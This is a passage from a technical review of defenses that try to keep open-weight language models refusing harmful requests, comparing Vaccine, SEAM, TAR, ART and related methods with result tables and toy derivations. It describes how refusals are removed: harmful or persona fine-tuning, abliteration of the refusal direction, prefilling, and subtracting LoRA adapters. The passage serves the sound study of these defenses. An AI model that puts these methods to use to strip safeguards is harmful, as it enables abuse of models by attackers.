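The researchers tested Vaccine on Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, most of them from a harmless text-classification task. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers to 42.8% of test requests, compared with 52.6% for a model given ordinary refusal training and fine-tuned on the same data. When 20% were harmful, the rates were 56.6% and 60.0%. Even with no harmful examples, the Vaccine model's rate was 6.2 percentage points lower than the other model's, so more than half of the largest gap, 9.8 points at 5%, did not depend on harmful data.

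Vaccine's absolute safety was also poor, with the model giving harmful answers to 43.8% of requests before any customer data was added. Vaccine's results suggest that disturbing activations can partly protect a model against a small attack through a fine-tuning service, but the benefit shrinks as the share of harmful data grows. This pattern is consistent with LAT's failure against the longer, fully harmful attacks in TamperBench.

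### SEAM

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tried to make harmful fine-tuning self-defeating. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker's gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg_a. For a small step, the loss on harmless answers then changes by about

−η g_a · g_b.

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this number is negative, and the attacker's step improves harmless answers too. If they point in opposite directions, it is positive, and every step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains the model to make the gradients oppose each other by minimizing

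L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_a, g_b).

L_unlearn lowers the probability of harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The constants α and β balance the terms. An exact update for the cosine would need second derivatives, so the researchers estimate it by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

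Wang and colleagues report that weak attacks on SEAM models produced little harm, while strong attacks made the models unusable. The defense may weaken during fine-tuning because its loss controls the gradients only at the released weights, and the gradients' directions can change as the weights change. An attacker could also mix harmless examples into the fine-tuning data to repair the damage.

### Abliteration against TAR and SEAM

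In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested both defenses with attacks that involve no fine-tuning. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their TAR training simulated only 4 to 16 attack steps instead of the original method's 64, so it may have given weaker protection.

For abliteration, they tried 96 different edits of each model and counted a request as answered if any of the edited models complied. This favors the attacker, but ten edits chosen using a separate set of requests still achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of all 96. For prefilling, they began every answer with the same opening.

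The table gives attack success rates in percent on HarmBench and two other collections of harmful requests. It shows both figures where the paper reports two.

| Requests | Version | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Original | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 or 77 |
| AdvBench | Original | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
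| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 or 68 |
| BeaverTails | Original | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration, which raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 1% to 93%. SEAM relies on opposing gradients, which don't affect abliteration because it edits the model without taking gradient steps.

TAR's result on HarmBench is unclear. The main results show a rise from 29% to 33%, but a later analysis gives 77% for what it describes as the same full search. The higher figure is more plausible, because the later analysis also reports 52% for just five random edits, and a search through all 96 should do at least as well. Either way, TAR resisted abliteration better than the original model, although it complied with far more plain HarmBench requests before the attack.

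Some of TAR's resistance may be due to the model being less capable or to the choice of grader. The TAR model's MMLU accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% for SEAM. In another experiment, with a different model grading the answers, abliteration succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests rather than 26%.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in three other models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Harmful responses increased substantially when the researchers combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and also when they removed the refusal direction.

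### Protection against prompts

Training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning does not reliably make it resist jailbreak prompts. In the 2024 comparison, TAR's refusal model was the hardest to make harmful through fine-tuning but the easiest to jailbreak beforehand. One of Tamirisa and colleagues' own experiments suggests why. When they left out the initial safeguard and trained the biology model only against simulated attacks, its WMDP accuracy was 47.3% before an attack and 35.5% afterwards. TAR's main loss measures safety only after an attack, so it does little to stop the model from answering harmful questions before one.

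SEAM did somewhat better under prefilling. The attack succeeded less often against SEAM than against the original Llama-3.1 on all three sets of requests, though the gap was only one percentage point on HarmBench and three on AdvBench. SEAM also trains directly on refusals, which could explain the difference without the opposing gradients. On a small Qwen model, prefilling succeeded more often against SEAM (34% of BeaverTails requests) than against the original (27%).

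There is less evidence on whether training against fine-tuning protects a model from jailbreak prompts than on whether prompt hardening survives fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues used a fixed opening, which is a weak attack, and did not try prompts optimized against each model with methods such as GCG or PAIR. A defense that looked safe in their test might do much worse against a stronger prompt. Still, neither kind of training can substitute for the other, because jailbreak-hardened models lose their refusals under harmful fine-tuning and TAR can leave a model easier to jailbreak than before.

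### Training against more than one attack

Kuo and colleagues also developed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which developers can add to another defense. ART simulates abliteration during training, choosing the layer where the edit most increases the probability of harmful answers. It then calculates a weight change that would make those answers less likely in the edited model and applies that change to the original weights, a shortcut TAR also uses.

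On a Gemma model with about 1 billion parameters, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% and prefilling's from 20% to 5%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Adding ART to existing defenses lowered abliteration's success rate from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR.

They then tested several defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately and together. Their fine-tuning attack used 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and followed the procedure Huang and colleagues used for Vaccine. The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails, in percent.

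| Version | Harmful fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM + ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR + ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

This is a controlled test of combining ART and TAR, since it includes the original model, each defense alone and both together. ART made abliteration much less effective but did not protect against fine-tuning. TAR helped mainly against fine-tuning, and the combination protected against both attacks. However, the combined model still answered 43% of harmful requests after a fairly mild fine-tuning attack. SEAM barely reduced the harm from fine-tuning, perhaps because the attack data was 90% harmless and could offset the damage that SEAM is supposed to cause.

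*Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) proposes a defense for models used in education against both adversarial prompts and poisoned fine-tuning data. It assumes that both attacks exploit the same weakness in the model's ability to refuse harmful requests. Even if that is right, ART's results suggest that strengthening refusal against one attack may not strengthen it against another.

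Kuo and colleagues' combined experiment on Llama-3.1 covered two kinds of tampering but not jailbreak prompts. A similar test of prompt hardening could compare an unchanged model with copies trained using RR alone, TAR alone, and both together, as Tamirisa and colleagues suggested. The order of training could matter, because training for the second defense might weaken the first. TAR's resistance to fine-tuning survived the addition of ART, but RR's resistance to jailbreak prompts might not survive the addition of TAR, because TAR made the biology models more willing to answer harmful requests.

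## Why the two kinds of robustness come apart

Prompt hardening partly protected models against abliteration and, in the case of CRL, against fine-tuning on harmless text. It did almost nothing against well-tuned harmful fine-tuning. Several explanations fit parts of this pattern, and more than one could be true.

### A worked example with two weights

A toy example shows how a model can withstand every small change to its activations and still lose its refusals within a few gradient steps. Suppose a model computes a refusal score w · h, where h is a pair of activations from a harmful request and w is a pair of weights. It refuses when the score is positive. With w = (3, 4) and h = (1, 1), the score is 3 + 4 = 7.

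An attacker who can only disturb the activations adds a change of length 1 to h. The score falls most when that change points directly against w, and it then falls by the length of w, √(3² + 4²) = 5. Even then the score is 2, so the model refuses whatever direction the attacker picks.

An attacker who can change the weights can lower the score by gradient descent. The gradient of the score with respect to w is h, so with a learning rate of 1, each step subtracts h from w and lowers the score by h · h = 2. The score goes from 7 to 5, 3, 1 and then −1, so the model stops refusing at the fourth step. By then w is (−1, 0), and the model also complies with similar requests that the attacker never trained on, such as one with h = (2, 1), whose score has dropped from 10 to −2.

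With a larger margin, the attacker needs more fine-tuning steps, but enough steps will still overcome it. If w were (6, 8), the score would start at 14 and the attacker would need seven steps, or fewer with a higher learning rate. The larger weights would not help against disturbed activations, because a change of length 1 could now lower the score by 10, so the model would withstand only disturbances shorter than 1.4, as before. The two kinds of robustness therefore depend on different quantities in this example.

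This example is simpler than a transformer, where fine-tuning changes many layers at once and refusal is not a simple product. But theoretical work on real training methods has found a related limit. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed a defense called SpecDef that provably slows fine-tuning when the attacker does not adapt to it. They also proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training against a broad class of such defenses, including SpecDef, though this requires a linear increase in the size of the model.

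Forcing an attacker to take extra steps can still help if the attacker has a small budget. Under the weaker attack that Hossain and colleagues tested, a tuned version of Booster, a defense against fine-tuning, lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base Llama-3-8B. The TAR variant lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every model defended with either method scored at least 0.82.

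### Suppressed capabilities

One explanation is that hardening suppresses a capability but leaves it in the weights, where fine-tuning can recover it.

The strongest evidence is how quickly capabilities recover. A single gradient step undid most of the unlearning methods Che and colleagues tested. *How does fine-tuning affect your model?* adds evidence from synthetic tasks, where pruning and probes showed that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities.

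If this explanation is right, a model that has been maliciously fine-tuned should give answers about as good as the original's, and a model that never had the capability should resist that fine-tuning for longer. Results for the CRL model match the first prediction, and results for models trained on filtered data match the second.

TAR is the main evidence against the suppression explanation. It withstood most of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks, yet Qi, Wei and colleagues found that the TAR models they tested still had much of the biology knowledge. TAR's damage to general ability complicates the comparison, but the results suggest that a capability can remain in the weights and still be slow to recover. Suppression alone also cannot explain why circuit breakers on Llama-3 resisted abliteration, since the model presumably had the same capability then as when it was attacked with fine-tuning.

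### Small changes to the weights

Suppression might be easy to undo because the change that produced it was small. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) investigated this with small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with something to apply it to, and only some combinations were unsafe. In English, for example, asking for the design of a bicycle or the history of bombs is harmless, but asking for the design of a bomb is not. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe combinations with a fixed "null" token.

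The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning. All three made small changes to the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, and these changes mainly affected unsafe inputs. They moved those inputs toward the null space of the layer's weight matrix W, the set of inputs x for which Wx = 0, so the layer passed on less of what it would otherwise have computed. Safe and unsafe inputs also formed separate clusters in the activations, in the small transformers and in Llama chat models.

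RR and CRL train LoRA adapters, so their changes to the weights are low-rank. A hardened matrix is W₀ + BA, where W₀ is the original matrix and BA is the adapter's change, so subtracting BA restores W₀ exactly. An attacker who can download the original model doesn't need to do the subtraction. More generally, harmful fine-tuning only has to cancel the effect of BA on harmful requests, which should be easier than teaching the model something new.

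Pruning experiments also suggest that refusal depends on a small part of a model's weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which removing a particular 3% of the weights made a model's safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

If this explanation is right, defenses installed by larger or more widely spread changes to the weights should take longer to remove. R2D2 seems to be evidence against this, since its training was long and harmful fine-tuning still removed most of its resistance. But R2D2 uses much of its computation to search for prompts, so its long training may not have changed the weights much. A better test would measure the size and rank of the change that each method makes to the same model, then count the fine-tuning steps needed to undo it.

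Removing a defense also requires the right change to the model. Abliteration is a low-rank edit, but it had almost no effect on Llama-3-8B when it used RR's own refusal direction.

### Different parts of the model

Jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning may also disrupt refusal at different stages of the model's processing. Jain and colleagues found that jailbreak inputs produce activations closer to those of safe inputs, so the small change that safety training makes to handle unsafe inputs does not take effect. Training the model to resist jailbreaks could fix this by teaching it to recognize disguised requests as harmful. But that would do little against fine-tuning that leaves the model able to recognize harmful requests and changes how it responds to them.

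In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found a fine-tuning attack that works roughly this way. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on either ten harmful examples or the ten obedient-persona examples from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). Each attack raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

They then used probes, built from the original chat model's activations, to check whether each layer still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In the original model, the distinction was clear from about layer 14 of 32 onward. After training on harmful examples, it remained clear in the middle layers but weakened sharply beyond layer 19. After persona training, it was almost as clear as in the original at every layer, so the model still represented the requests as harmful even though it answered them.

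The two attacks also had different effects on the first word of the answer. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, then converts the scores to probabilities. Harmful examples lowered the logits of common refusal openings such as "Sorry" by an average of 7.0, compared with 3.9 for persona examples. Both attacks raised the logits of openings such as "Here" by about 4. Even when the researchers forced the attacked models to begin with as many as 50 tokens of a refusal, the models produced unsafe text about half as often as they did without it.

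Leong and colleagues compared two fine-tuning attacks on only one model, and did not compare either with jailbreak prompts. They showed that attacks with similar effects can work differently inside a model. This makes it plausible that jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning also work differently, but does not establish it.

If the difference is real, hardening that strengthens the harm signal in the middle layers should help against disguised requests, but not against fine-tuning that changes how later layers use that signal. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning only the upper layers of a hardened model. The explanation would gain support if the model stopped refusing harmful requests while probes in its middle layers still detected harm, and if fine-tuning only the lower layers removed fewer refusals.

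The abliteration results fit this explanation best. Jailbreak prompts and abliteration both seem to suppress the refusal direction, and hardening a model against one partly protected it against the other. But in Che and colleagues' experiments, benign fine-tuning behaved more like a prompt attack than like harmful fine-tuning, so attacks can't be divided simply into prompts and weight changes.

### How harmless data can erode refusals

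Springer and colleagues offer a geometric theory of why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals at all. It starts from the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how much the model's predictions on safety-related text change when the weights move in each direction. For a small change Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

If F is large in a few sensitive directions and close to zero in all others, only movement along those few does much damage. A random change to billions of weights would almost certainly move them very little in those directions, which might suggest that unrelated training is safe.

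But fine-tuning does not move the weights at random. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient turns as the weights change. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−t g + (t²/2) H g.

Even if g has no component along the sensitive directions, Hg may have one, and the weights then move into those directions in proportion to t². Safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. This main result of the theory requires three things, which the researchers together call the Alignment Instability Condition: safety depends on a few sensitive directions, fine-tuning initially avoids them, and curvature then bends its path into them.

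The gradient from harmful data points along the sensitive directions from the start, so movement along them grows with t and the loss of safety grows with t². Early in training, t² is much larger than the t⁴ for harmless data, which would explain why harmful examples break refusals sooner.

The derivation assumes smooth losses, very small training steps and a model that starts out optimal for its safety goals, though the researchers show that a weaker local condition can replace the last assumption. The proof does not establish the t⁴ law as stated, because its lower bound on the damage subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than the t⁴ term when t is small. The bound can therefore be negative early in training, where the law is supposed to apply.

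The experiments support part of the theory, since F was concentrated in a few directions. The researchers also fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average rating for six of the datasets.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
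|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, random examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Alpaca, examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

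In Springer and colleagues' LoRA experiments, fine-tuning on summaries or mathematics left the Llama model's harmfulness score unchanged, although they write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. The same mathematics data raised Qwen's score to 3.63. Whether harmless data increases harmfulness therefore depends heavily on the model.

For each fine-tuned model, the researchers also calculated how far the weights had moved along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap mostly separated the damaging datasets from the others, except for the selected Alpaca examples, but with LoRA it did not. The overlap measures only where the weights ended up, so it can't show whether curvature moved them there. The researchers did not measure that effect because it requires too much computation for models of this size.

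None of their models had extra jailbreak hardening. The theory implies that hardening would slow this kind of erosion only if it made safety less sensitive to weight changes or weakened the curvature effect. The training objectives of R2D2, LAT, RR and CRL target neither. The theory also implies that a short test on harmless data could miss damage that appears in a longer run.

### Flatness and random weight changes

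Another way to protect refusals might be to train the model until small weight changes barely affect them. Researchers call such a solution flat, because the safety loss rises slowly in the surrounding region. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measure this with a robustness gap,

Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ),

where f is the loss on safety data, v is random noise and ρ sets its size. A small gap means that random changes to the weights do little damage on average.

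To reduce the gap, they add a short stage of zeroth-order optimization after ordinary safety training. This method estimates a gradient by comparing the loss at two disturbed versions of the weights,

[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] v / 2β,

so training responds to how the model behaves in the region around its current weights, not just at one point. They proved that, for a smooth loss, one sufficiently small step of this kind lowers the expected gap when ordinary training has already converged.

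They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with weight noise, activation noise and quantization, which stores or computes numbers at lower precision to save memory. The table gives HarmBench attack success rates in percent. The last column includes a version of the method that updates only the layers most sensitive to disturbance.

| Disturbance | Original | After 100 steps of safety training | After zeroth-order stage |
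|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Weight noise | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| Activation noise | 25.7 | 21.1 | 19.9 |

The zeroth-order stage lowered the attack success rate by at most 2.4 points, while the ordinary safety training before it lowered the rates under disturbance by 4.6 to 12 points. The original model's refusals were also not especially fragile under weight noise. The noise that raised its attack success rate from 10.7% to 16.7% also more than doubled its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, so the damage was not specific to safety.

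Random noise is a poor stand-in for an attacker. When ρ is small, the robustness gap is approximately

(ρ²/2) × the sum of the curvatures in all directions,

so it reflects an average over directions, while fine-tuning follows one direction chosen to do damage. In the toy example, a gradient step points exactly along h. If w and h had eight billion entries instead of two, a random step of the same length would typically change the score about 90,000 times less, because two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. A model could be very flat by Liu and colleagues' measure and still lose its refusals to a few targeted steps. They tested only untargeted disturbances, so their results don't show that flatness slows harmful fine-tuning.

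### When protection should carry over

LAT suggests a condition for carryover. Suppose training has made a model refuse a request x under every disturbance of its activations up to length ε. Fine-tuning changes the model's first layers from f to f′, which shifts the activations by

δ = f′(x) − f(x).

If δ is no longer than ε and the later layers have not changed, the model has already learned to refuse in this situation. For a single layer with weight change ΔW and input z, the shift is at most ‖ΔW‖ ‖z‖. If every gradient is no longer than G, then T steps with learning rate η keep the shift within ε as long as

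T ≤ ε / (η G ‖z‖).

So protection should survive fine-tuning that is brief or whose gradients barely affect the activations on harmful requests. But this isn't guaranteed in practice, because latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for harmful disturbances to the activations without proving that it has found the worst, and fine-tuning usually changes the later layers as well.

The results for benign and malicious fine-tuning broadly fit this explanation. A model hardened with CRL, which also trains on activations, had a lower harm score than the unhardened model after benign fine-tuning, but the two scored the same after malicious attacks. When Hossain and colleagues trained their own CRL versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average scores under malicious attacks were again within 0.04 of the undefended models'. Leong and colleagues found that training on harmful examples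 shifted activations much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, so harmful data should exhaust the allowance for such shifts sooner. Vaccine's advantage also shrank as the harmful share of the data rose.

However, harmless data is not enough to satisfy the condition. Longer training on Wikipedia undid RR's suppression of biology knowledge, and 400 harmless conversations removed most of the protection from a probe-trained model. Results can differ even between two datasets without harmful content. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, RepNoise helped against the more damaging dataset but did slightly worse than the ordinary model on the milder one. Training on the obedient-persona data raised the harmfulness of the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.02 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and that of the RepNoise version from 1.03 to 3.4. After training on Alpaca, the ordinary model rose from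 1.02 to 1.68 and the RepNoise version from 1.16 to 2.13.

The length of the shift cannot fully explain the harm either. In Leong and colleagues' experiment, persona training shifted the activations on harmful requests only about as much as harmful training shifted them on harmless requests, yet both attacks made the model almost equally harmful. A limit on the length of δ would miss such an attack if the attack mainly changed how the later layers respond. To test the condition properly, researchers would need to fine-tune hardened and unhardened copies of one model, track the shift on harmful requests after each step, and see whether refusals fail when the shift passes ε. Repeating the run with the later layers frozen would show how much of the failure comes from changes to those layers.
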